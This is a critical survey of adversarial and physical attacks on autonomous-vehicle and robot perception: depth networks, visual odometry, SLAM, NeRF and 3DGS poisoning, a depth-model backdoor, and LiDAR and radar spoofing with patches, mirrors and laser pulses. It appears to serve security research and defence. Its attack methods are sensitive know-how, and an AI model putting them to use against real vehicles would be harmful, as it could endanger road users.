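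The errors can be much larger than 10%. *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports an attack that raised a car's estimated distance from 20 metres to 80.

An attacker without access to the network's internals would have more difficulty. In tests by Wong and colleagues, noise designed for one network did not work on others, although noise designed for two networks together misled both. *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024) reports that a query attack on Monodepth2 caused a mean error of only 0.92 metres after 5,000 queries, compared with more than 10 metres for white-box attacks.

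### Depth from two images

A stereo pair contains the measurement that a single image lacks, so stereo networks might be expected to resist such noise. Wong, Mundhra and Soatto (2020), in *Stereopagnosia*, tested three of them on KITTI images at reduced resolution. They counted a pixel as wrong if its disparity was off by more than 3 pixels and more than 5%. Random noise had almost no effect, even at the 2% limit. Designed noise had a large one:

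| Network | How it finds matches | Wrong pixels, no attack | One-step attack, 0.2% limit | One-step attack, 2% limit | Repeated steps, 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AANet | Correlates features from the two images | 1.3% | 4.2% | 42.1% | About 87% |
| DeepPruner | Matches patches of features | 1.2% | 5.9% | 59.9% | 100% |
| PSMNet | Stacks the features and learns the comparison | 3.3% | 38.1% | 97.3% | 100% |

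The two networks that explicitly compare features were more resistant. Wong and colleagues suggest that explicit matching ties the output to the images, while the learned part fills in areas such as sky and blank walls, where the images do not determine depth. Weak noise caused errors mainly in those areas. Stronger noise also changed the estimated depth of textured surfaces, where the two images contain enough information to calculate it.

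A score of 100% gives little indication of how large the errors are. For two cameras 0.3 metres apart with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 3-pixel error makes an object at 15 metres appear to be at 13.0 or 17.6 metres, and an object at 60 metres appear to be at 37.5 or 150 metres.

The noise transferred better between stereo networks than between monocular ones, but unevenly. Noise generated in repeated steps on AANet caused PSMNet to get 48.1% of pixels wrong, while noise generated on PSMNet caused AANet to get only 8.5% wrong. Wong and colleagues attribute the transfer to the task of stereo matching, because a surface 1 metre away produces the same disparity whether it belongs to a cat or a tree.

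This attack has no obvious physical equivalent because the researchers calculated separate noise for the left and right images, whereas a real pattern would look nearly the same to both cameras. An attacker would also need access to both image streams and the network's parameters, and preparing the noise took about 29 seconds per image pair. A patch has to mislead the network with nearly the same pattern in both images. Xing and colleagues designed such a patch using RAFT-Stereo and found that it also misled other stereo networks on recorded driving scenes, to varying degrees.

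### Large pretrained models

Many newer depth models build on a general-purpose image encoder, a network that turns an image into features for other networks to use. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) targets one such encoder, DINOv2, instead of the depth output. Changing pixels by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels significantly increased depth error on indoor images. An attacker who knows only a widely used encoder might therefore be able to affect several systems built on it.

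In *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) attacked VGGT, a large model that takes one or more photographs and outputs depth maps, camera poses and a point cloud in a single pass. They used VGGT's gradients to train a second network that produces noise for any new set of photographs in 50 to 500 milliseconds. An attack that starts a new search for each scene takes 25 to 200 seconds. The 2020 studies had argued that their noise took too long to calculate for live use. That argument is now much weaker, although an attacker still needs access to the images.

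Song and colleagues measured the change in VGGT's point cloud by its Chamfer distance from the original. For eight photographs of an everyday object, the distance was 2.01 with their noise, 1.96 with a separate 20-step search and 0.67 with random noise. Designed noise changed the reconstruction only about two to three times as much as random noise, although they call the effect of random noise negligible. The gap was far larger in the stereo tests. The test images came from general photo collections, not from driving or flight.

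*Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (2025) measures depth-estimation errors that occur without an attacker, which are the natural comparison for the attack results. It varies object positions, cameras, materials and lighting in generated scenes.

### How a pose error grows along a path

A wrong depth map may affect only one frame, but odometry carries each error forward. Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, write the estimated motion over L frames as a product,

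δ(total) = δ₁ · δ₂ · … · δ_L

where each δ is a matrix containing the rotation and shift between two successive frames. Each shift is relative to the direction the camera faced at that moment, so one wrong rotation turns the whole of the remaining path.

Suppose a car drives straight ahead and moves 1 metre between frames. If the software underestimates every step by 1 centimetre, the position is wrong by 1 metre after 100 frames. A single rotation error of 1 degree at the start causes a sideways error of 1.7 metres over the same distance. If every frame adds a rotation error of b radians in the same direction, the sideways error after n steps of length s is roughly

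s · b · n² / 2

Errors of 0.1 degrees per frame, all with the same sign, add up to a position error of almost 9 metres after 100 frames. With random signs, they would partly cancel and typically leave an error of about 1 metre. An attacker who can choose the sign can therefore cause a much larger position error than the size of each individual error suggests.

### Attacks on pose networks

Chawla, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Pose Estimation*, tested adversarial attacks on SC-Depth, which trains a depth network and a pose network together. The pose network estimates the camera's motion from two successive images. The white-box attack added noise to both images and was tested on two KITTI drives with 1,591 and 1,201 images. The noise was designed to increase the network's training error in the untargeted version and to produce a particular wrong motion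 in the targeted versions.

The table shows how many times larger the average frame-to-frame errors became on the two drives.

| Intended error | Largest change to a pixel (of 255) | Rotation error | Translation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 16 | 3.1 and 3.3 times | 2.5 and 3.2 times |
| Turning in the opposite direction | 4 | 18.5 and 17.8 times | 4.8 and 5.8 times |
| Moving backwards | 4 | 3.7 and 3.2 times | 2.2 and 2.3 times |
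| The whole motion reversed | 4 | 8.4 and 7.8 times | 1.5 and 3.1 times |

Reversing the turns did the most damage. If a car turns 90 degrees left and the software records 90 degrees right, the estimated path continues in the opposite direction. Even a change of one brightness level per pixel added false loops to the estimated path. Making the network output backward motion was harder.

Targeted noise also increased drift in two other pose networks, one with a very different architecture, but it did not destroy the overall shape of their estimated paths. Untargeted noise did not transfer.

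Noise designed for the pose network increased the depth network's error by at most 4%, and noise designed for the depth network had just as little effect on pose. When one model estimates both, noise designed for one may also affect the other. Song and colleagues designed their noise only to distort VGGT's point cloud, but it also damaged the depth maps and camera poses, which come from the same network.

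The attack by Chawla and colleagues would be difficult to reproduce even with access to a live camera stream. They calculated the noise separately for each pair of images, so most frames are altered one way as the second image of a pair and another way as the first image of the next pair. An attacker would have to supply both versions, which probably means altering the data just before it enters the network.

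### A patch inserted by software

Chawla and colleagues tested a digital attack, adding noise to whole images from a recorded dataset. Li and colleagues wrongly list the study as a physical attack that used patches. Pasting a patch into those images would also be a digital test, because no camera would have recorded the patch. Software would set its exact colours, sharpness and position, which printing, glare, motion blur and automatic exposure can change in a physical test.

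Nemcovsky and colleagues did use a patch, and they tried to model some of these effects. For each frame, they prepared one image with a black patch in the scene, I₀, and one with a white patch, I₁. The altered frame is

I = I₀ + H(P) · (I₁ − I₀)

where H(P) is the pattern P warped to fit the camera's viewpoint, with values from 0 to 1. A poorly lit patch therefore has low contrast, as it would in reality. By the definitions used here, this is a simulated physical attack, although its title calls it physical.

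The main tests used a computer-generated city, with a patch 30 metres square on the side of a building. The patch covered about 22% of the image. The target was TartanVO, an odometry network, which also received the true length of each movement. Without the attack, TartanVO's position error after 10 metres of flight was about 26% of the distance travelled. A patch designed for one path raised this to 103%, and a single patch raised it to 61% on paths that the researchers had not used to design it. Random patterns slightly reduced the error. A smaller patch, still almost 19 metres square, raised the error to only 31%.

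The effect was smaller in recordings from a real drone indoors, where the patch covered about 9% of the image. On new paths averaging 1.56 metres, the error rose from roughly 15% to 19% of the distance, or from 23 to 30 centimetres. In a simulated test where the navigation software also used the estimates to choose its next movement, the error after 45 metres was about 63% without the patch and 71% with it. TartanVO was so inaccurate even without the patch that this last test is weak evidence of how an attack would affect a working drone.

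Patterns can also make a camera's position ambiguous. *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* (2025) places a disc of identical segments behind the objects in a scene to disrupt DUSt3R, a pretrained model that estimates camera poses. A disc with N segments looks the same after a turn of 360/N degrees, so several camera directions can fit the same background. The attack optimises the segments with full access to DUSt3R, but segments with natural textures also caused considerable errors in various models.

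### SLAM with a learned feature detector

Visual SLAM usually begins by finding distinctive points, called features, and following them from frame to frame. ORB, the best-known traditional detector, uses hand-written rules, while newer detectors use neural networks. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (Gkeka, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on GCN-SLAM, which combines a neural-network detector with the rest of ORB-SLAM2, a traditional system.

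The researchers calculated noise that would mislead an ordinary image classifier, then added it to GCN-SLAM's input. This transfer attack between tasks requires no knowledge of the SLAM system. They used indoor recordings from the TUM dataset, which include a colour and a depth image for each frame. The results below are for noise in the colour images with a strength of 0.10, nominally five times the 2% limit in the stereo tests.

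| Recording | Average position error without attack | With attack | Frames without a pose, no attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning in a room | 0.21 m | 0.39 m | 0% | 75.8% |
| Looking at the floor | 0.33 m | 0.47 m | 14.0% | 26.8% |
| Desk | 0.02 m | 0.04 m | 0% | 0% |
| Two desks | 0.04 m | 0.07 m | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Whole room | 0.16 m | 0.63 m | 0% | 38.5% |

When GCN-SLAM lost track of its position, the researchers used its last known pose as the estimate for the missing frames. The position errors therefore partly measure how far the camera moved after tracking failed.

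Gkeka and colleagues explain that the noise creates false features in smooth areas and shifts real ones. Because the noise differs in each frame, the features no longer match from one frame to the next. The noise had the least effect on the desk recordings, which contained many objects. Altering the depth images had a more drastic effect, leaving the system unable to estimate a single pose.

The study did not compare the attack with random noise of the same strength, so it does not show how much of the damage came from the attack's design. The results also vary erratically with attack strength. When the researchers altered only areas containing detected objects, the system lost 91.9% of frames in the two-desk recording at a strength of 0.005, but none at 0.05 or 0.10. One lost match at a difficult moment may be enough to end tracking, so chance may strongly affect each figure.

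The same noise disrupted DXSLAM, another system with a learned detector. At a strength of 0.10, DXSLAM lost 97% of frames in the whole-room recording, but it lost 52% even without an attack.

### LiDAR scan matching, and learned versus classical methods

LiDAR SLAM, which often uses no neural network, can be attacked through scan matching, the step that fits each new scan to earlier ones. Li and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Yoshida and others that disrupted this step with small, well-timed changes to LiDAR scans. As a result, position errors accumulated and the map became inconsistent. A distorted map can then cause further errors in matching later scans.

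Li and colleagues classify this attack as white-box. Classical scan matching has no learned parameters, so the label presumably means the attacker knows the matching method and has access to the scans. The method uses a published formula and is predictably weak in places such as corridors. Attackers can also try to disrupt scan matching with lasers, or use repeated textures to cause false loop closures in visual SLAM.

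It is still unclear whether learned components are more vulnerable than classical ones. Gkeka and colleagues did not run ORB on the same altered images, and their explanation would apply to ORB too, because ORB detects sharp local contrasts, which noise can create. The stereo results are better evidence that learning adds a weakness, since the network without explicit matching failed at the lowest noise levels. However, all three stereo networks were learned, and Wong and colleagues did not test a fully classical method on the same altered images.

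### Scene models: attacks during use

An ordinary NeRF learns a single scene from photographs. A generalisable NeRF trains on many scenes beforehand, then renders new views of an unfamiliar place from a few photographs without further training. Because those photographs are its input, altering them is an attack during use.

NeRFool, a 2023 study by Fu and others, showed that small changes to a scene model's input photographs could disrupt the views it renders. Horváth and Józsa developed a targeted version the same year. According to Li and colleagues, the altered photographs made the model render a realistic but false scene. Song and colleagues add that such views can mislead an object detector. Both attacks find the alterations in repeated steps, which makes them slow to apply to changing scenes.

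A NeRF stores both colour and density, its record of where matter is. An attack that changes only the colours would not affect a robot that plans its path from the density, but it could mislead one that finds its position by comparing rendered views with its camera images.

### Scene models: attacks during construction

An ordinary NeRF or 3DGS scene is trained on photographs, so altering them is a poisoning attack. The attacker needs access only once, before or during the model's construction, but the error reaches every vehicle that later loads the model.

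IPA-NeRF, an "illusory poisoning attack", makes small changes to the training photographs so that the finished model renders an attacker-chosen image from one particular viewpoint. Other viewpoints look normal, so checking the model from a few random positions would probably miss the attack.

Poison-Splat instead targets the memory and computing time needed to build the scene. 3DGS starts with relatively few blobs and adds more where the rendered views do not yet match the photographs well. Photographs altered to contain more fine detail need more blobs, which use more of both resources. Li and colleagues describe the result as a denial of service. The scene might still look right, but a computer with limited memory could fail to finish it.

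An attacker with access to the finished file could also change the blobs directly. MPAM-3DGS, a 2025 attack that Song and colleagues cite, does this to reduce image quality.

Depth networks can also be attacked during training. *BadDepth* (2025) plants a backdoor in monocular depth models, so that a trigger in the image changes the predicted depth of a chosen region and leaves the rest of the depth map intact. Simple patch triggers worked as well as BadDepth's on unaltered digital images, but much less well than BadDepth's when the viewpoint or surroundings changed. BadDepth's training data includes such variations.

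### Do vehicles depend on these scene models?

Some research robots already navigate with learned scene models. Li and colleagues cite work by Adamkiewicz and others on collision-free navigation in a NeRF, and two systems, Splat-Nav and SAFER-Splat, that navigate with 3DGS maps. None of these examples is a production car or a commercial drone. Ordinary vehicles can use LiDAR maps, odometry and object detectors without a learned scene model.

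The attack studies do not test these robots either. Li and colleagues label the targets "NeRF Navigator" and "3DGS Navigator" in their table, but the datasets they list for Poison-Splat and for Horváth and Józsa's work are collections of photographs and rendered objects, with no moving vehicle. The risk would be greatest for a system like SAFER-Splat, which builds its map while the robot is operating. An attack that slows mapping could leave such a robot without an up-to-date record of the obstacles ahead.

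## Physical tests with objects and printed patterns

An attacker who prints a pattern or builds an object has less control over the sensor data than one who edits it directly. For example, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, one pixel covers 2 centimetres of a surface 20 metres away, so the camera blurs finer detail and noise designed pixel by pixel would mostly disappear.

### Designing for many views at once

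Researchers deal with this by simulating the sensor inside the search. Software works out what the sensor would record from a candidate object, passes the result to the network, and then changes the object instead of the data. For a LiDAR, the simulation is mostly geometry. If a beam leaves the sensor at point o in direction u and hits a flat face that contains point v and faces in direction n, the measured distance is

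R = n · (v − o) / (n · u)

The measured distance R changes smoothly when the face moves slightly, so the software can calculate how each change in shape would alter each point and, through the points, the detector's output. This method is called differentiable rendering. For example, moving a face back 5 centimetres at right angles to its surface moves the point 5 centimetres along the beam if the beam meets the face head-on, and 10 centimetres if the face is tilted by 60 degrees. The calculation fails at the object's edges, where R jumps when the beam misses the object and measures the background instead.

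An object designed for one view may not work from the next, so the search usually covers many simulated views:

maximise over p the average over t of E(F(g(p, t)), y)

Here p is the object or pattern, t is a set of conditions such as distance, angle and lighting, and g(p, t) is the simulated sensor data. As before, F is the system, E is the error and y is the correct output. Athalye and others named this method expectation over transformation in 2018 and used it to design a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labeled as a rifle from most angles.

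A pattern can have a high average error without having a persistent effect. Suppose pattern A causes a depth error of 15 metres at one of three distances and none at the other two, while pattern B causes an error of 4 metres at all three. A has the higher average, 5 metres against 4, but its error would vanish as the car moved. The average also covers only the conditions the researchers simulated.

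### Objects that hide a car from LiDAR

The earliest well-known attack of this kind is LiDAR-Adv (2019). Cao, Xiao and others searched for shapes that the LiDAR detector in Baidu's Apollo driving software would miss, first with an evolutionary search that needed no gradients and then with a differentiable renderer. They also 3D-printed objects and scanned them with a real LiDAR. Tu and others (2020) designed an object that hides a car when placed on its roof. They reported an 80% success rate, but this was on recorded scans to which they had added the object with software.

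Few later studies shared their code or set-ups, and differences in hardware made the results hard to compare. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, proposed a common protocol. The object starts as a slightly flattened ball on a car's roof, and the search moves its corner points within fixed limits while keeping the surface smooth. The success rate is

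(p₀ − pₐ) / p₀

where p₀ is the detector's average precision without the object and pₐ its precision with it. In the study's main comparison, the best result against PointPillars on KITTI was 44%. This means that average precision fell from 77.6 to 43.2, not that 44% of the cars disappeared, so it can't be compared directly with the 80% of Tu and others.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the ball before any optimisation. The table gives success rates from the same comparison, in per cent, on KITTI and on KITTI-CARLA, a similar dataset recorded in a driving simulator.

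| Detector | KITTI, plain ball | KITTI, method of Tu and others | KITTI, best new design | KITTI-CARLA, plain ball | KITTI-CARLA, best new design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 15.3 | 22.4 | 37.3 | 48.3 | 61.9 |
| PV-RCNN | 21.5 | 7.0 | 32.0 | 41.2 | 40.5 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.2 | 21.5 | 29.8 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| SECOND | 9.6 | 12.7 | 17.5 | 47.0 | 46.1 |

The new designs worked clearly better than the ball on KITTI, the dataset used to create them. On the simulated recordings, the ball did just as well against three of the four detectors. Much of the effect there evidently came from having any bulky object on the roof, perhaps because the detectors' training data rarely included one. The advantage on KITTI also shrank when the objects were designed using other detectors, without access to the target. Against Voxel R-CNN, these objects reached 11.1% to 15.6%, compared with 11.2% for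 the ball.

The measured success rate also depends on how boxes are compared. Against PointPillars, it drops from 44% to 24% when the comparison uses only the view from above, ignoring height. In some of the attacks counted as successes, the detector may therefore have found the car in the right place but drawn a box of the wrong height.

Cheng and colleagues' only physical test was a small demonstration with a 3D-printed object on a small car, and they do not report the number of trials. They left real-world tests out of the formal protocol because these are expensive and not standardised. They also set the reflectivity of every point to zero, although real LiDARs record reflectivity and detectors may use it. One demonstration is weak evidence for their conclusion that simulation can substitute for physical testing.

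### Mirrors and missing points

A mirror misleads the sensor instead of the network, so it needs no search. If a beam travels a distance d₁ to a mirror and another d₂ to a wall, then returns the same way, the LiDAR measures

R = d₁ + d₂

and places the point straight ahead along the original beam. With the mirror 8 metres away and the wall 5 metres from the mirror, a false point appears 13 metres away, behind the mirror. A beam that the mirror sends towards the sky produces no point at all.

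Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, recorded both effects in a closed car park and an adjacent road, with one model of LiDAR on the roof of a test car. In the removal test, the car stood still and a mirror blocked its view of a traffic cone 4 metres ahead. The cone was missing from the point cloud in all eight 10-second runs. An ordinary board would also have hidden the cone, but the LiDAR would have registered the board as a solid obstacle. It doesn't register the mirror as one, and a car that drove on would hit the mirror first.

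The distance was also very short. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking, so failing to detect an obstacle only when it is 4 metres away matters mainly at low speed.

In the addition test, a driver approached a set of mirrors from about 20 metres away at 8 kilometres per hour. False points appeared in all nine arrangements, and larger mirrors produced denser clusters. The mirrors' angle affected where the cluster appeared and how long it lasted. The approach took about 9 seconds, or 90 scans. At 50 kilometres per hour it would take 1.4 seconds, or 14 scans, so a cluster visible for only part of the approach might disappear before a tracker could confirm it.

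Yahia and colleagues fitted formulas to these recordings for use in a simulator. The formulas matched the selected runs closely, but they are based on only one sensor and a few mirrors. The researchers also write that the number of false points grows more slowly than the mirror's area, but their fitted exponent of 1.25 implies that it grows faster.

In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) used materials that return few points to the LiDAR. An ordinary object blocks the beams and leaves a gap, or shadow, behind it in the point cloud. Their attack creates the shadow without the object, and the detector may then report an object that isn't there. A defence that only looks for objects without shadows would miss this attack because it fakes the shadow. The tests covered distances of 1 to 14 metres.

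### Patches that change the depth in a single image

*Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches* (2022) describes printed patches for the back of a vehicle. Cheng, Liang and others tested a patch covering one ninth of the rear by driving three routes with a real vehicle. The mean depth error exceeded 6 metres. A 3D detector using the estimated depth found the target in 5.2% of video frames, down from 90.7%. Continuous video is much stronger evidence than a few photographs because it shows that the error lasts.

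A flat patch looks half as wide from 60 degrees to one side as it does from the front, and it isn't visible at all from the other side of the car. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) therefore covers the whole vehicle with a designed texture. In the physical test, printed textures on model vehicles caused depth errors of more than 10 metres. A scale model close to the camera can cover the same pixels as a real car farther away, but its focus, reflections and surroundings differ, so the test is weaker evidence about traffic than one with a full-sized car would be.

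*π-Jack*, a black-box attack from 2024, uses patterns to alter the perspective cues around a target, which increased the mean depth error by more than 14 metres. The reported lane-change errors and collisions occurred in a driving simulation.

The pattern can also be on the road instead of the obstacle. In *Beware of Road Markings*, Liu, Wu and others (2024) found that various depth networks trained for driving rely heavily on the road surface when they estimate an obstacle's distance. They disguised their patterns as road markings and tested them on datasets and in real scenes. The networks' reliance on the road fits van Dijk and de Croon's finding that MonoDepth estimated distance from where an object meets the ground. Unlike a patch attached to one vehicle, a pattern on the road can affect the estimated distance to any vehicle that stops near it.

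### Stereo cameras

*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a texture for a vehicle's full surface and reports tests in simulation and on real stereo images. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes PatchHunter, which searches through types of pattern instead of adjusting individual pixels.

To test PatchHunter, researchers drove a small ground vehicle towards two patches, one found by the pattern search and one optimised pixel by pixel. The vehicle's cameras were 0.3 metres apart and 1.8 metres above the ground, about as high as on an SUV. In each test, the vehicle collected about 144 image pairs before stopping 2 metres from the patches. Two recent stereo networks, Mocha and Monster, estimated depth from the images.

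The researchers had no LiDAR to measure the true distance, so they used software estimates as the reference, with distinctive colours that made matching easier. The reported errors are therefore differences between two estimates. If the reference were off by 1 pixel at a disparity of 20, its distance would be off by about 5%. That is small compared with the effect of a patch that seems to disappear, but not compared with a subtle shift.

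### Is simple repetition enough?

Xing and colleagues placed a plain repeating patch 7 metres away, and RAFT-Stereo estimated its distance at 7.1 metres. They then added regular gaps between the repeated elements. The estimate was 7.2 or 12.7 metres with gaps in one direction, depending on the direction, and 14.1 metres with gaps in both.

Xing and colleagues also turned patterns from two earlier digital attacks into patches, one of them based on repeated texture. Across five networks, the repeated pattern made only 4.6% to 8.3% of the patch's pixels appear much too far away. An improved design that optimised the gaps and the texture together reached 55.3% on PSMNet, 92.4% on STTR and 97.1% on DeepPruner. They acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair, because the earlier patterns were not designed as patches.

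The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a study led by Sara Rampazzi for ACM CCS, a security conference in November 2026. The team found instead that a small, well-placed repeating pattern can change the estimated depth, and that the weakness affects multiple sensors, classical algorithms and neural networks. In one test, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Part of the vehicle then seemed close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

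| | Xing and colleagues | University of Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Repeated textures, with and without gaps | Stripes and a checkerboard-like pattern |
| Size | 0.89 by 1.26 metres for the optimised patches | "Small", without a figure |
| Targets | Five networks and one commercial depth camera; RAFT-Stereo alone for the 7.1-metre result | Multiple sensors, classical algorithms and networks |
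| Test | Patches added to recorded images, then printed ones | Projection onto a vehicle, and simulation |
| Measure | Estimated distance, and share of pixels placed much too far away | Change in estimated depth, and whether it could trigger a response |
| Direction of the error | Farther | Closer in the vehicle test, either way in general |

The two results may be compatible. A black-and-white checkerboard has sharp edges and plain areas in both directions, so it is more like the patterns with gaps than the plain repetition that failed. Classical algorithms usually rely more on small areas of the image than RAFT-Stereo does, which could make them easier to mislead with a small pattern. And Xing and colleagues' pixel measure counts only errors that make the patch look much farther away, so a pattern that made it look closer would score zero.

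Patches described as "small" are also hard to compare. A patch of 0.89 by 1.26 metres would cover nearly half of the back of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.4 metres high. On the present evidence, a repeating pattern can mislead a stereo system, depending on the pattern's edges and size and on the matching method. Testing the same checkerboard on RAFT-Stereo and a classical algorithm, at the same size and distance, would settle much of the disagreement.

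Xing and colleagues' physical evidence is weaker than their digital results. They had no stereo camera that recorded ordinary colour images, so they took one picture with a phone, moved the phone 30 centimetres and took a second. The printed patches still appeared too far away, but the errors were smaller than in the digital tests, which the researchers attribute to the lighting and imprecise camera positions. Patches also disrupted an Intel RealSense depth camera, even when rotated, but the researchers show this only in pictures and give no error figures.

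### The University of Florida team's defences

Rampazzi points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker. The team therefore tried to fix the matching instead of training networks on more examples. For classical algorithms, they added a step that recognises repeated patterns and keeps the software from choosing the wrong depth. They modified neural networks to respond differently to such patterns. They tested their approach in simulation and with a real vehicle and sensors at a controlled facility, but the university's announcement doesn't include success rates.

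Many classical stereo programs contain a simpler check, which compares the best match with the next best one elsewhere. If the mismatch scores are 10 and 40, the best match is clear. If they are 10 and 11, the program leaves the pixel blank. This avoids a false distance but leaves a hole in the depth map, and planning software that treated the hole as free space would be no safer.

### False loop closures in visual SLAM

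Duplicating textured areas in a scene can also mislead visual SLAM. This attack, by Ikram and others, exploits the two steps by which such software usually recognises a place. The software first converts each image into a list of visual features and looks for an earlier image with a similar list. It then rejects most chance resemblances by checking whether the matched features have a consistent geometric arrangement.

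Identical posters can pass both checks. Suppose two copies hang 30 metres apart in a corridor, and a robot views each from 2 metres away. The features and their arrangement match, so the software calculates that the camera has returned to its earlier pose. It then adds a loop closure with a displacement of zero instead of 30 metres. The geometric check correctly shows that the posters are identical, but it does not show that they are in the same place.

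The posters need enough matching features to outweigh the different surroundings. Shop signs, doors and safety notices can cause the same confusion by accident.

Researchers have applied the same idea to newer pose networks. *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* reports that repeated textures made patches significantly more successful in physical tests in recent studies. This led the attack's designers to look for other regular patterns that confuse camera pose estimation.

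### Surfaces that change a radar echo

Passive attacks on radar change the echo instead of transmitting a signal, so they don't have to match the timing of the radar's chirp, a major difficulty for active spoofing. The three passive attacks in Li and colleagues' table of radar attacks are TileMask, MetaWave and mmHide.

The strength of a radar echo is proportional to

σ / R⁴

where R is the distance and σ the radar cross-section, a measure of how much energy an object sends back towards the radar. The fourth power makes hiding difficult. If a surface reduces a car's cross-section to one sixteenth, the distance at which the radar can detect the car only halves, for instance from 150 metres to 75. Making a small object conspicuous is easier, since a suitable shape can send far more energy back than a flat panel that reflects it elsewhere.

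TileMask attaches a few reflecting objects to a vehicle to mislead a neural network that detects objects in radar data. Such an attack can succeed by changing the echo's pattern enough that the network no longer recognises a car, even if the radar still receives a strong echo. A system that brakes for any strong echo ahead, without classifying it, might therefore be unaffected.

MetaWave uses tags made of metamaterials, which contain structures smaller than the radar's wavelength (about 3.9 millimetres for automotive radar at 77 gigahertz). These structures determine how much of a wave the tag absorbs, and the direction and polarisation of the reflected wave. The tags can weaken a real target's echo or add a false one. Because the structures respond to particular frequencies and angles, a tag that works on one radar may be less effective on another or from the side.

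### Coverings on the sensor itself

*Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes the Perspective-Shift Attack, which researchers from Munich presented in August 2026. The attacker places a particular tape over a LiDAR or camera. The tape travels with the vehicle, whereas an object on the road affects the vehicle only while the object is in view. The attacker has to touch the vehicle, but both sensors are accessible from outside.

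If a covering on a camera bent all incoming light by 1 degree, an object 50 metres away would appear 87 centimetres to one side, enough to confuse a parked car with one in the lane. The error would be in every frame, so tracking would not filter it out. But it would be easier to detect than a printed patch that alters the estimated depth of one object, because the whole scene would shift by the same angle relative to the map and the other sensors. Comparison with an uncovered camera could also reveal the shift.

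### Built, recorded or simulated

The table compares the studies that describe their tests most clearly.

| Study | Physical evidence | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR-Adv | 3D-printed objects scanned by a LiDAR | Simulated scans |
| Tu and others | None in the reported success rate | Object added to recorded scans |
| Cheng and colleagues, LiDAR | One small demonstration | Datasets and a driving simulator |
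| Yahia and colleagues | Mirrors in a closed area, one LiDAR, 8 km/h or less | Simulator based on the recordings |
| Cheng, Liang and others, single-image depth | Three routes with a real vehicle | Driving datasets |
| Xing and colleagues | Printed patches, a phone and a depth camera | Recorded driving scenes |
| *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* | A ground vehicle, about 144 image pairs per test | Datasets |
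| University of Florida | A projected pattern on a vehicle | Simulation |

Yahia and colleagues' removal test succeeded in all eight runs, but so few trials leave the true success rate uncertain. Even if the runs had been independent repeats under identical conditions, an attack that works 69% of the time would succeed in all eight about one time in twenty. The hundred or so scans in each run add little evidence because neither the car nor the mirror moved. The 144 image pairs from an approach to a patch have a similar limitation, since neighbouring pairs share the same light, patch and camera.

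Researchers also choose the distances, angles and backgrounds, often after simulations have shown where the attack works. A successful test proves that the error can occur with a real sensor, which no digital experiment can do, but its success rate doesn't apply to every approach a vehicle might make. Khan and colleagues name limited real-world testing as a gap in the research. Researchers would often learn more by repeating a test with another sensor, in rain or after a week of dirt on the pattern than by achieving a higher success rate at the original site.

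## Physical tests with light, laser pulses and radio waves

Researchers have repeated LiDAR spoofing tests with new sensors, at longer distances and at higher speeds, and each round of tests has disproved an assumption from the previous round. A LiDAR can register an attacker's light as an echo of its own pulse, but the effect depends mainly on the timing of that light and the model of LiDAR.

### Sixty false points on a bench

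In 2015, Petit and others sent a LiDAR's own pulses back to it, which could create false points only behind the attacker's device. In 2017, Shin and others predicted the LiDAR's next pulses, which let them place false points closer to the sensor than the device was, but only about 10.

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Zhou and colleagues raised the number of fake points to about 100, of which 60 were stable, across 8 degrees of the sensor's view. They targeted the Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating LiDAR whose 16 lasers fire in a fixed sequence, so an attacker who detects one pulse can predict when the others will follow.

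The researchers produced 60 false points in an indoor bench test. They then added the false points to point clouds recorded on roads in California and ran the object detector from Baidu's Apollo driving software on the edited recordings. The detector found no false obstacle when they replayed existing patterns, tried 100 angles or tried 100 random shapes. A white-box search for arrangements of points that exploited the detector's weaknesses succeeded in about 75% of attempts. The physical evidence is limited to the bench test, because the false car appeared only in the edited recordings.

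The white-box search was also specific to Apollo. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, designed 20 patterns that fooled a later version of Apollo, but none of them fooled PointPillars or PointRCNN. All three detectors shared another weakness, though, because they accepted a car right in front of the vehicle with as few points as a distant or partly hidden car returns, even when nothing could have hidden the missing points. A real car just ahead returns about 2,000 points. The number falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a car with 2,000 points at 7 metres would have about 61 at 40 metres.

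Copying these sparse shapes to a position 5 to 8 metres ahead succeeded about 80% of the time and required no knowledge of the detectors. By then the equipment could produce 200 stable points. However, Sun and colleagues also added their points to recordings and assumed that an attacker could place each point where the pattern required.

### Removing points instead of adding them

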